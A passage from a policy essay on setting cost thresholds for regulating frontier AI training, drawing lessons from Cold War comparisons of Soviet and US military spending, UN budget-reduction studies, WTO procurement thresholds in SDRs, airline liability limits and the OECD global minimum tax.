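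A public futures market might have supplied a more trustworthy price, because traders lose money if the reference price is wrong. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, described plans by CME, the Chicago exchange company, to launch contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes on that date. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME missed the date because the American regulator had not approved the contracts. Futures would not make the price steady, however. 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, notes that computing can't be stored like oil. Nobody can stockpile chip hours in a glut and sell them in a shortage. Averaging the index over a year or two would make the threshold steadier but slower to respond to price changes.

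Only a scheduled review can sensibly account for algorithmic progress. No price index measures it, and automatically applying an estimated rate produces the absurd $176,000 threshold in the last row of the table, which would cover the university laboratories that a cost trigger is meant to exempt. Reviewers could look at what models built at different costs can do, then decide how many smaller developers to include. The aims of covering capable models and sparing smaller developers conflict more each year, and a committee can at least choose between them openly.

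Dollar thresholds would need frequent review. Some existing treaties revise their money thresholds every few years, but if the cost of a given capability falls 8.3-fold a year, it falls nearly 70-fold in two years. Even at the 3.5-fold annual rate in *Certified Safe*, it would fall about 12-fold. Anthropic's suggestion of a review at least once a year looks like the minimum.

Governments might also fail to agree on a new figure, which would leave the old one in force. The treaty could include a default, such as an automatic cut of 28% a year to match the hardware trend, unless the parties vote otherwise. That would have lowered $100 million in 2024 to about $52 million in 2026. At April's rents, $52 million buys 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of what the original sum bought at Clark's price, so the parties would have had to vote during a chip shortage to raise the threshold.

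## Soviet and American military budgets: an earlier attempt to compare spending

Choosing one price list for several countries is an old problem in arms control. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each cut their military budgets by 10%. Western governments answered that nobody could compare the budgets or check the cuts, and UN experts worked on that problem until 1985. Their work is the closest precedent for a treaty that depends on measuring what rival states spend.

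### A cut of one tenth

Soviet diplomats had suggested budget cuts several times since the late 1940s, and in 1954 they asked for a reduction of at least a third within a year. The 1973 proposal was milder. It also asked the five governments to give part of the savings to developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Reduction of military budgets* (1988). The General Assembly adopted the proposal that December, but only as a recommendation.

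China voted against the proposal. When the UN asked for help with a follow-up study, China's representative refused in a letter that called the proposal "an out-and-out fraud" meant to cover up a Soviet arms expansion (United Nations, 1974).

Western governments had a more technical objection. The Soviet Union published a single figure for defence each year, about 18 billion roubles, without a breakdown. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put actual spending in 1970 at 40 to 45 billion roubles. If that estimate was right, a tenth of the published budget was only about 4% of what the Soviet Union spent. The government could also have moved that sum into a civilian ministry's accounts without giving up any weapons.

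A percentage cut is easier to measure than a cost trigger in one respect, because each country can calculate it in its own currency. The five governments would still have needed a common definition of military spending and a way to remove inflation. If prices rise 10% in a year, an unchanged dollar budget buys about 9% less. They would have needed to convert currencies only to judge whether the cuts were fair, but fairness mattered a great deal to governments that suspected each other of spending more.

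### Counting forces and pricing them in dollars

The CIA compared the two military efforts without Soviet cooperation, using a method explained in its *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980). Analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to list the Soviet forces and everything that supported them. They estimated what each item would cost in the United States, multiplied the quantities by those prices and added the results. The total was what Americans would have had to pay to build the same force and to staff and run it as Soviet commanders did. This was an imputed cost, as in SB 1047's cost test.

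The analysts defined spending the same way for both countries. They added the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work to the American budget, for example, and left out military pensions on both sides. For 1979 they put the Soviet total at about $165 billion and the American total at $108 billion, a Soviet lead of roughly 50%. They thought the Soviet figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than 10%, though they conceded this judgement was partly subjective.

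Their confidence varied with the kind of spending.

| Kind of spending | Share of the Soviet dollar total, 1970–79 | Basis of the estimate | CIA's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of uniformed personnel | About 35% | Number of personnel times American pay | Highest |
| Weapons and buildings | About 30% | Mainly production rates and weapon characteristics | Substantial |
| Operation and maintenance | About 20% | Estimated activity of the forces | Somewhat lower |
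| Research and development | Most of the rest | A rough estimate for the whole category | Much lower |

The CIA estimated Soviet military pay by assigning each of the 4.3 million people in uniform, about twice the American number, the salary of an American with the same duties. The estimate was reliable as a count of people but odd as a measure of spending, because Soviet conscripts actually earned a few roubles a month. Excluding uniformed personnel on both sides reduced the Soviet lead in estimated spending for 1979 from 50% to 40%.

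The CIA also estimated costs in roubles. It put Soviet spending in 1976 at 52 to 57 billion roubles at 1970 prices, growing by 4% to 5% a year, which implies about 60 billion in 1979. Measured in roubles, the Soviet lead was only about 30%. At the official exchange rate of roughly $1.50 per rouble, 60 billion roubles came to about $90 billion, less than the Americans spent, but the Soviet government set that rate rather than an open market.

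### The index-number problem

Economists call the gap between the 50% and 30% figures the *index-number problem*. It arises because countries buy more of whatever is cheap at home. The table shows two imaginary countries that spend only on soldiers and aircraft. Labour is cheap in Eastland, so it hires many soldiers, while Westland relies on aircraft.

| | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5 million | 2 million |
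| Aircraft bought in the year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost at Westland's prices ($10,000 per soldier, $10 million per aircraft) | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| Cost at Eastland's prices (4,000 roubles per soldier, 10 million roubles per aircraft) | 30 billion roubles | 38 billion roubles |

Eastland looks 20% larger in dollars, and Westland looks 27% larger in roubles. Both calculations are correct. Each country looks larger at the other's prices because soldiers, which Eastland has in large numbers, are expensive in dollars, while aircraft, which Westland has, are relatively expensive in roubles.

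Better intelligence about Soviet forces could not have removed this gap. Economists often use the geometric mean of the two ratios, which gives a Soviet lead of about 40% for 1979. This convention treats both price lists equally, but a government that preferred one of the two ratios would have no mathematical reason to accept the mean.

### Holzman's criticism

Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, argued for years that the CIA exaggerated Soviet spending. He objected to the prominence of the dollar comparison, which gave the higher figure, and he also doubted the rouble comparison. The CIA had no real rouble prices for some advanced American equipment, because Soviet factories could not make it or could have made it only at enormous cost. Holzman thought the agency had priced American forces too low in roubles and that the true Soviet lead on that measure was below 30%, if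 there was one.

The CIA had always been open about the index-number problem. *A Dollar Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1965-1975* warned that dollar prices tended to overstate Soviet programmes. In a later memo, the agency's director of Soviet analysis conceded that the comparison was controversial and occasionally misused, and that it might cause "as much public confusion as insight". But he defended it as a consistent measure of trends and the only way to compare particular military missions, such as air defence.

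That is a reasonable defence of the method for intelligence work, but it doesn't address Holzman's complaint about the size of the gap, which was the number politicians quoted. The gap was also changing. For 1983 the CIA estimated $235 billion for the Soviet Union and $204 billion for the United States, a gap of about 15%.

After the Cold War, a review committee appointed by the House intelligence committee found that the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending had been too high. Holzman (1994), in *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, broadly agreed with the review's criticisms but thought they were too lenient. Soviet evidence hasn't settled the matter. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, discusses a 1982 document of uncertain authenticity that suggests the Soviet Union spent much more than Western analysts believed.

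### The 1976 revision

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in roubles, and raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) called this a serious miscalculation of how defence fitted into the Soviet economy.

The CIA's picture of Soviet forces had hardly changed, but new information on Soviet prices showed that weapons cost far more roubles than its analysts had assumed. For example, 1,000 new tanks priced at 100,000 roubles each would total 100 million roubles. If analysts then learned that each tank cost 200,000 roubles, the total would double, although the army had no additional tanks. The total in dollars would stay the same, because it depends on what a tank costs in America.

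The revision showed that the Soviet arms industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought, so the same forces placed a heavier burden on the economy. This mattered for predicting how long the Soviet government could keep up its spending. The revision was not evidence of a stronger army, but under a treaty that limited spending in roubles, it would have counted as a huge increase.

### The UN's expert groups

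In 1973 the Assembly also voted 93 to 2, with 26 abstentions, for a companion resolution asking for an expert study (UN General Assembly, *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members*, 1973). That study led to others. The experts first addressed the most basic obstacle, that governments defined military spending differently, by designing a standard reporting form. Its rows listed what the money bought, such as pay, weapons, buildings and research, and its columns listed the forces that used it.

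Fourteen countries volunteered to test the form, but neither the Soviet Union nor China was among them. The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1981) describes how the experts assessed the results and agreed unanimously on how to improve the form. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly put the form into regular use and asked the experts to work on two harder problems, comparing spending between countries and years and verifying an agreement to reduce it.

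To compare the budgets, the experts decided to build military price indexes and military PPP rates. A price index tracks the cost of the same items from year to year, so that governments can separate inflation from a real increase in spending. A military PPP rate uses only military costs, such as a sergeant's yearly pay and the prices of a truck and a ton of aviation fuel, and weights each by its share of military spending.

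The index-number problem affects these rates too. In the example above, Eastland's forces cost 30 billion roubles or $60 billion, which gives a military PPP rate of 0.50 roubles per dollar. Westland's cost 38 billion roubles or $50 billion, which gives 0.76. The experts had to choose one of these rates or average them.

The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986) reports that a group of experts met six times between 1983 and 1985 and produced price indexes and purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, but only for the countries that had agreed to take part. Their work showed that economists can build a PPP rate for one sector if governments hand over detailed prices. The governments whose spending worried the others most did not provide them. The Soviet Union first submitted the UN's form for reporting military spending in 1990, and China in 2007.

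No budget treaty followed. Western governments would not negotiate cuts without figures they could check. Soviet leaders treated the figures as secrets and the demand for them as a way of avoiding disarmament. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union was spending 77.3 billion roubles on defence, nearly four times the amount in the published budget. By then negotiators were making progress by limiting weapons directly, which inspectors could count without knowing their cost. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles, and a 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe.

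### China and the United States today

Analysts now have the same arguments about China. Its official defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion, but it also pays for some military activities from other budgets. Some estimates put the true figure near $700 billion. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, reject those estimates because they count off-budget items inconsistently for China and the United States and use unsuitable PPP rates.

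VoxEU's *Why military purchasing power parity matters* explains why neither an economy-wide PPP rate nor the market exchange rate suits military spending. Chinese soldiers' pay, converted to dollars at the market rate, would hire far fewer American soldiers, but the price of a weapon may depend much less on local wages. Fravel and colleagues therefore apply different rates to different parts of the budget, much as the DeepSeek example did with chips and wages.

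*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Fravel and colleagues put China's military spending at $471 billion. That is about 1.4 times the figure at market exchange rates, which implies about $336 billion at the market rate. The table also converts the same spending at the economy-wide rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar used in the DeepSeek example, and compares each figure with the $1.3 trillion that they count for the United States on the same definition.

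| Measure of Chinese spending in 2024 | Amount | Share of comparable US spending |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget, market rate | $232 billion | 18% |
| Fuller count, market rate | $336 billion | 26% |
| Fuller count, separate rates for each kind of spending | $471 billion | 36% |
| Fuller count, economy-wide PPP | About $690 billion | 53% |

The choice of conversion rate alone can double the estimate. The economy-wide rate gives a figure close to the $700 billion that the authors reject. Their own figure is better founded, but CSIS notes that China doesn't publish detailed prices for military goods, so analysts still have to guess which Chinese and foreign items are comparable.

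The choice also has political consequences. A War on the Rocks article by the same researchers warns that an underestimate can leave a country unprepared and an overestimate can feed an arms race. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* stresses that converting at the market rate hides how much cheaper goods and services are in China. A treaty's conversion rule would probably attract similar advocacy, since any rate would favour some country's developers.

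### Chips, power and engineers

Training a model takes chips, power and engineers, and each raises a different measurement problem. Electricity is the easiest because it costs about 3% of a chip's hourly rent, so even a rate that was wrong by half would barely affect the total.

Engineers' pay, like soldiers' pay, can differ widely between countries for the same work. A treaty could copy the CIA's method and count every engineer at one standard salary. Low wages would then no longer make a developer's spending look small, but governments would have to accept that engineers with the same job title do equal work. The case of soldiers suggests that governments would argue about this.

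The index-number problem returns if export controls make chips more expensive in one country than in another. The following example uses invented prices, with Chinese prices converted to dollars at the market exchange rate. Engineers are cheaper in China, and chip-hours are cheaper in the United States.

| | Chinese laboratory | American laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers employed for a year | 160 | 60 |
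| Chip-hours | 15 million | 30 million |
| Cost at Chinese prices ($150,000 per engineer, $4 per chip-hour) | $84 million | $129 million |
| Cost at American prices ($500,000 per engineer, $2 per chip-hour) | $110 million | $90 million |

If each laboratory uses its own country's prices, a $100 million trigger covers neither. With American prices it would cover only the Chinese laboratory, and with Chinese prices only the American one. Counting only computing on a single type of chip would avoid this, because the American laboratory would have twice the chip-hours, and so twice the cost, whichever country's prices were used. With several types of chip the problem remains, because a new chip may cost four times as much as an old one in one country and twice as much in another.

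Holzman's point about missing prices also applies to chips. If a country's developers can't legally import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, there may be no local rental price for working out the cost of a training run on them. An inspector who used smugglers' prices, or scaled up the rental price of an older chip, would be guessing, as the CIA did when it priced American equipment in roubles.

The CIA's error margins are also a reason for caution, because the agency was least sure about research and development, the category that includes training an AI model. Analysts could photograph ships and missile silos, but they had to infer the size of a research programme from signs such as staff numbers and new buildings. Inspectors with access to a data centre's logs would know much more.

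The 10% margin also applied to the estimate for the whole Soviet military, where some errors offset others, and the CIA warned that it could be much wider for single items. An inspector enforcing a cost trigger would have to price one project at a time, and so could not count on errors offsetting each other in the same way.

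## International agreements that already contain money thresholds

No spending treaty ever used the UN experts' exchange rates, but governments already apply fixed sums of money across many currencies in other fields. These sums determine which public contracts are open to foreign bidders, how much airlines can owe for lost cargo, and which companies must pay a minimum rate of tax. The agreements handle changing exchange rates fairly well. They also rely on amounts that an outsider can check, which a training run often lacks.

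### Public contracts and the SDR

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement requires governments that join it to let companies from other member countries compete for their larger contracts. The agreement sets the thresholds for which contracts are large enough in *special drawing rights*, or SDRs. The International Monetary Fund bases the SDR's value on a basket of five currencies: the dollar, euro, yuan, yen and pound. One SDR was worth $1.33 in October 2024.

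The SDR basket reduces the effect of any one currency. The yuan makes up about 12% of it, so if the yuan lost 10% against the other four currencies, the SDR would fall by only about 1.2% in dollars. A threshold set in SDRs would then rise by nearly 10% in yuan, roughly matching the increase in the yuan price of a Chinese developer's imported chips.

Most members use a threshold of 5 million SDR for building work. The table shows its value for contracts in 2026 and 2027.

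| Currency | 5 million SDR |
|---|---|
| US dollars | $6,683,000 |
| Euros | €5,404,000 |
| Yen | ¥1 billion |

The dollar figure comes from the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the US rules for federal purchasing, and the euro figure comes from Boyle's *Public Procurement Thresholds for 2026-2027*. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat gives the yen value, but Japan set its threshold for central government building work slightly lower, at 4.5 million SDR.

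Each government converts the SDR sum into its own currency:

national threshold = SDR sum × average price of one SDR over a past period

Japan averages the IMF's yen rate over the two previous calendar years and uses that average for two years, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). The United States and the EU also revise their figures every two years. A buyer therefore knows the threshold in its own currency well before it plans a contract, and a sudden move in the exchange rate doesn't affect the threshold until the next revision. A treaty with a cost trigger could use almost the same method. A threshold of 75 million SDR would be about $100 million, or ¥15 billion at Japan's current rate.

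The method has side effects for countries whose currencies move a lot. Japan's 4.5 million SDR threshold has not changed, but its value in yen has risen by half since 2014.

| Contracts signed in Japan's fiscal years | 4.5 million SDR in yen |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | ¥600 million |
| 2016–17 | ¥740 million |
| 2022–23 | ¥680 million |
| 2024–25 | ¥810 million |
| 2026–27 | ¥900 million |

A Japanese ministry planning an ¥850 million building had to admit foreign bidders in March 2026 but not in April, because the WTO threshold in yen had risen. The EU-Japan Centre's *New WTO thresholds announced* (2026) warned that the weaker yen could leave fewer contracts open to European companies.

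The national figures don't match exactly either. At ¥166 to the euro, the official rate quoted by the EU-Japan Centre, ¥1 billion is about €6 million, so the EU's threshold is roughly a tenth lower than a direct conversion. Other members have little reason to object, because a lower threshold opens more European contracts to them. A cost trigger with the same gap would place duties on European developers at a lower level of spending than on Japanese ones, and the Europeans would probably object.

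An exchange rate doesn't correct for inflation. If prices rose equally everywhere, 5 million SDR would convert to the same number of dollars and buy less. The UK government's *UK-New Zealand Free Trade Agreement* deals with this by adjusting the SDR sum before converting it:

new threshold = old threshold × (1 + weighted average inflation over three years)

The inflation rate is the average change in general price levels across the five economies whose currencies make up the SDR, weighted by each currency's share. If that rate were 9%, a threshold of 5 million SDR would rise to 5.45 million. The two countries would then convert the new threshold at a three-year average exchange rate.

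Several US trade agreements adjust their thresholds for US inflation instead, which makes them depend on one country's statistics office. In January 2026 the US Trade Representative could not update the thresholds in eight agreements because a lapse in government funding had delayed the data (Federal Register, 2026). The old figures stayed in force until February, while the WTO thresholds appeared on time.

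### How a buyer values a contract

A public body has to decide whether a contract exceeds the threshold before it knows the final price, so it uses its own estimate of the contract's maximum total value. If a ministry honestly estimates a building at $6.5 million and the winning bid is $7 million, the ministry doesn't have to start again. Developers would have faced a similar problem under SB 1047, because some duties began before anyone knew how long a training run would last, but the bill had no equally clear rule for honest forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

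The procurement rules in the EU–Canada trade agreement, reproduced in Lewik's *Article 19.2 Scope and coverage*, also forbid a buyer to split a purchase, or to choose a particular valuation method, with the intention of avoiding the rules. A similar clause in a cost trigger would forbid Google to pick the $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra over the $191 million one just to escape its duties. But an inspector would have to prove that intention, and Google could reply that many economists prefer the method that gives the lower figure. Naming one method in the treaty would be simpler.

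Under the 1994 version of the agreement, a buyer that rents equipment with no end date multiplies the monthly payment by 48, and uses this method whenever it is in doubt, according to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Nobody has to predict how long the rental will last. Applied to AI, the rule would value an open-ended $2.5 million-a-month cluster at $120 million, even if the developer used it for a single three-month run that cost $7.5 million. The rule therefore gives a definite value for the contract but a poor estimate of the run's cost.

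Procurement thresholds are enforceable because a public contract has a price that the seller quotes and the buyer pays, and usually has losing bidders who can complain if the buyer breaks the rules. A developer that rents all its chips also has a contract price, although the contract may cover several models as well as service to ordinary customers. A developer that owns its chips has no contract for the training run, and neither kind of developer has losing bidders with a reason to complain.

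Like other WTO rules, the agreement has a security exception, which also lets governments exclude arms purchases. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2026) counts 22 parties, which cover 49 WTO members because the EU is a single party. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* lists China and Russia among the countries still negotiating to join.

### A limit stated in gold

The SDR became common in treaties partly because an older unit had failed. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for lost cargo to 250 gold francs per kilogram. It defined the franc as 65.5 milligrams of 90% pure gold, which made the limit 14.7 grams of pure gold per kilogram. While governments kept official gold prices, anyone could use them to convert the limit into dollars or pounds.

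In 1978, the United States repealed the law that set its official price of gold. In March 1979, Franklin Mint gave Trans World Airlines (TWA) 714 pounds of collectible coins to fly to London, and the airline lost them. Franklin Mint later valued the coins at $250,000. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, it had paid $544.96 for the freight and had not used its right under the Warsaw Convention to declare a higher value. The convention's liability limit therefore applied, but because the limit was set in gold, its dollar amount was unclear.

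According to vLex, the appeals court considered four ways of converting the gold franc. The table applies each to Franklin Mint's coins, using approximate prices and exchange rates from March 1979 except for the official gold price.

| What replaces the official gold price | TWA's maximum liability |
|---|---|
| The last official price, $42.22 an ounce | $6,476 |
| The SDR, at 17 SDR per kilogram | About $7,000 |
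| The ordinary French franc of 1979 | About $19,000 |
| The market price of gold, about $240 an ounce | About $37,000 |

The appeals court upheld the $6,476 for this shipment but ruled that American courts should stop enforcing the limit for later losses, because it no longer had an agreed value. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on the second point in *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corporation* (1984), holding that Congress had not meant to make the convention's limit unenforceable when it repealed the official gold price. It also accepted the figure of $9.07 a pound, which the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator, had set in 1974 and continued to use after the repeal.

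The result was predictable for airlines, but Franklin Mint could recover less than 3% of what it said the coins were worth. The law-journal note *Franklin Mint Corporation v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* calls $9.07 the lowest amount feasible under the convention. A court in another country could have chosen a different conversion, so a limit meant to be uniform could have varied nearly sixfold.

The treaty's drafters measured liability in gold, expecting governments to keep setting its price, and included no rule for what to do if governments stopped. A cost trigger tied to a chip-price index would carry the same risk, and the price might disappear sooner. SemiAnalysis stopped publishing an on-demand price for the H100 in February 2026. Unless a treaty that relied on that price had named a replacement, its parties would have had to argue about whether to use the last published figure, as the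 Americans did with gold.

### Airline limits since 1999

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which replaces the Warsaw rules between countries that have joined it, states its limits in SDRs and includes a procedure for raising them. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, calculates inflation from consumer prices in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR, weighted in the same way as the basket. If prices have risen by more than 10% since the last revision, the limits rise too:

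new limit = old limit × (1 + inflation since the last revision)

The latest increase in the Montreal Convention's liability limits used an inflation figure of 17.9%, according to Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999*. On 28 December 2024, the sum for a passenger's death or injury rose from 128,821 to 151,880 SDR, or about $202,500 at the rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). An airline must pay damages up to that sum even if it was not at fault, and must pay any damages above it unless it proves that it was not at fault.

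The cargo limit rose from 22 to 26 SDR per kilogram at the same time. Under the new limit, Franklin Mint could recover about $11,200 for its coins, still a small fraction of their claimed value.

Under the Montreal rule, an increase can take effect without each government's approval. According to IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, the new limits were to bind every member unless a majority registered disapproval by 30 September 2024. ICAO counted 140 members that October. By contrast, the dollar thresholds in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act could change beyond consumer-price indexing only if a legislature acted, so a failure to agree would have left the old sum in place.

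That procedure would suit a cost trigger, but the inflation formula would not. Compensation should keep up with consumer prices because passengers' families spend it on ordinary goods, whereas the price of computing usually falls. A threshold on AI would also need to be reviewed far more often than every five years.

### Cargo weight and chip-hours

The cargo rule caps an airline's liability at the weight of the cargo multiplied by an agreed price per kilogram, whatever the goods are worth. Courts in 140 countries can therefore apply it without learning the market value of every lost parcel. A trigger based on imputed training cost works in the same way, with an agreed price per chip-hour instead of per kilogram.

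The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a fixed price in SDRs for an hour on each type of chip. Like any agreed price list, this would in effect set the threshold in chip-hours.

But chip-hours are harder to check than weight. When a company ships a parcel, it and the airline both record the weight, and after a loss they have opposite interests in the size of the claim. A court then only has to settle a dispute between two parties who each know roughly what happened. A model's developer has complete records of its chip-hours, but if it runs its own data centre, no one else has an independent copy or a financial reason to challenge the total.

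### The €750 million test

The more recent global minimum tax needs rules for corporate groups as well as currencies. Under it, countries try to ensure that large multinational groups pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. The OECD's 2021 model rules, which countries adopt in their own laws, cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years.

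A government that writes the threshold in its own currency resets it each year, using the average euro exchange rate for the previous December. The four-year test then smooths out much of the remaining exchange-rate variation. Suppose an American group earns $800 million every year. The exchange rates below are close to the December averages from 2021 to 2024.

| Year | Dollars per euro | €750 million in dollars | Group with $800 million |
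|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | $848 million | Below |
| 2 | 1.06 | $795 million | Above |
| 3 | 1.09 | $818 million | Below |
| 4 | 1.05 | $788 million | Above |

The rules cover the group in the fifth year because it was above the threshold twice. One unusual exchange rate can't bring in a group that is comfortably below the threshold or remove one that is well above it.

This test would cover a fast-growing AI developer even later than New York's, which uses a single year's revenue. If a company had no revenue in 2024 and 2025 and €2 billion in each of 2026 and 2027, the tax rules would first cover it in 2028, possibly after it had released several frontier models.

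### Groups, mergers and states

The €750 million threshold applies to revenue in the *consolidated accounts* of the group's top company, which combine the revenue of every business it controls and leave out sales between them. If one subsidiary charges another $1 billion for chip-hours, the payment isn't counted. So the group can't cross the threshold, or avoid crossing it, by changing an internal price. A private group that doesn't publish consolidated accounts has to calculate its revenue as though it did.

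The model rules also cover changes in ownership. When two groups merge, officials add together their revenue for the years before the merger. When a group splits, the rules generally apply to a new group only if it meets the €750 million test on its own. A business can therefore still avoid the rules by splitting, but only if it gives up common control.

Like New York's revenue threshold, the test relies on accounts that auditors already check, and a manager who understates revenue to avoid the tax also makes the company look less successful. But consolidated accounts have no line for the cost of training one model. They may show total research spending or the price of all hardware bought in a year, but auditors don't normally certify how much of either belongs to one training run.

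A group's total excludes the revenue of companies in which it holds only a minority stake, so Amazon doesn't add Anthropic's revenue to its own. The tax rules also exclude government bodies that carry out public functions and don't run a business. They treat a state fund that manages public investments as separate from the companies it owns, so an AI company owned by the fund wouldn't have to count a state oil company's revenue, as it would under a literal reading of New York's law.

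Excluding government bodies makes sense for a tax, since a government gains little by taxing its own ministries, but an AI treaty would need to cover military laboratories. Treating state-owned companies separately doesn't help much, because an AI company with €5 million in sales would be far below the threshold no matter how much its government spent on its chips.

### The American arrangement

The €750 million threshold was fairly easy to measure, but the United States still objected to how other countries wanted to tax the groups above it. To see why, suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. Ignoring some allowances, the minimum tax requires another $6 million. The country where the group earned the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the *income inclusion rule*. If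 neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*.

American officials argued that their own taxes on foreign profits were enough. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the last two rules. Congress removed a proposed "revenge tax" from its legislation, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption for financial years starting in or after that month. They left domestic top-up taxes in place, so the low-tax country in the example can still collect the $6 million.

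Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems are strict enough. As of 5 January, only the United States qualified, according to the accounting network RSM. The parties plan to reassess the arrangement by 2029.

The exemption didn't change the €750 million threshold or how officials calculate it. American groups still meet the threshold, but they are exempt from part of the system because of their home country. An AI treaty would face the same pressure for exemptions, probably more strongly, because a few American and Chinese companies train most of the largest models. Either government could accept a $100 million threshold and then argue that its domestic safety law should replace the treaty's duties for its own developers.

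### Where the conversion stops helping

All three agreements use market exchange rates or averages of them, and none adjusts for what money buys in each country. Their parties have in effect decided that adjusting for purchasing-power parity (PPP) isn't worth the trouble. The choice matters for the Chinese developer in the earlier example, which spent 600 million yuan, partly on imported chips. That is about 62 million SDR at the market rate, below a threshold of 75 million, but about 128 million at the economy-wide PPP rate. A treaty that copied the procurement method would put the developer below the threshold without considering Chinese wages or electricity prices.

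A negotiator might well accept that, because neither side can easily manipulate the SDR and averaging over two years has few drawbacks. The largest revision to Japan's threshold in the table was 23%, and a change that size would matter only to developers fairly close to the threshold.

One estimate of Gemini Ultra's cost is less than a third of a 75 million SDR threshold and the other is nearly double it, so no choice of currency would have settled what the model cost. The procurement agreement, the airline treaties and the minimum tax don't require a choice between such estimates. The procurement agreement uses the value of a contract, the airline treaties set an amount per kilogram, and the minimum tax counts money received from outside customers.
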